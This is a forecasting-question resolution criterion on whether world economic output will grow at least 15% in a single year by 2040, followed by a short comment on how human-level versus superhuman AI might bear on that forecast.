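> In at least one calendar year up to and including 2040, inflation-adjusted world economic output will be at least 15% higher than in any earlier year. The forecast is judged by the World Bank's first full-year estimate, or by the International Monetary Fund's estimate if the World Bank publishes none. If neither publishes one, the forecast counts as false for that year.

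At 15% growth a year, the world economy would double in about five years. Growth is measured from the highest earlier year, so a recovery from a deep recession would not count. Human-level AI workers could make this forecast come true even if no machine ever surpassed people. A superhuman AI kept inside its developer's laboratory could win the contest in the first forecast and leave world output almost unchanged.
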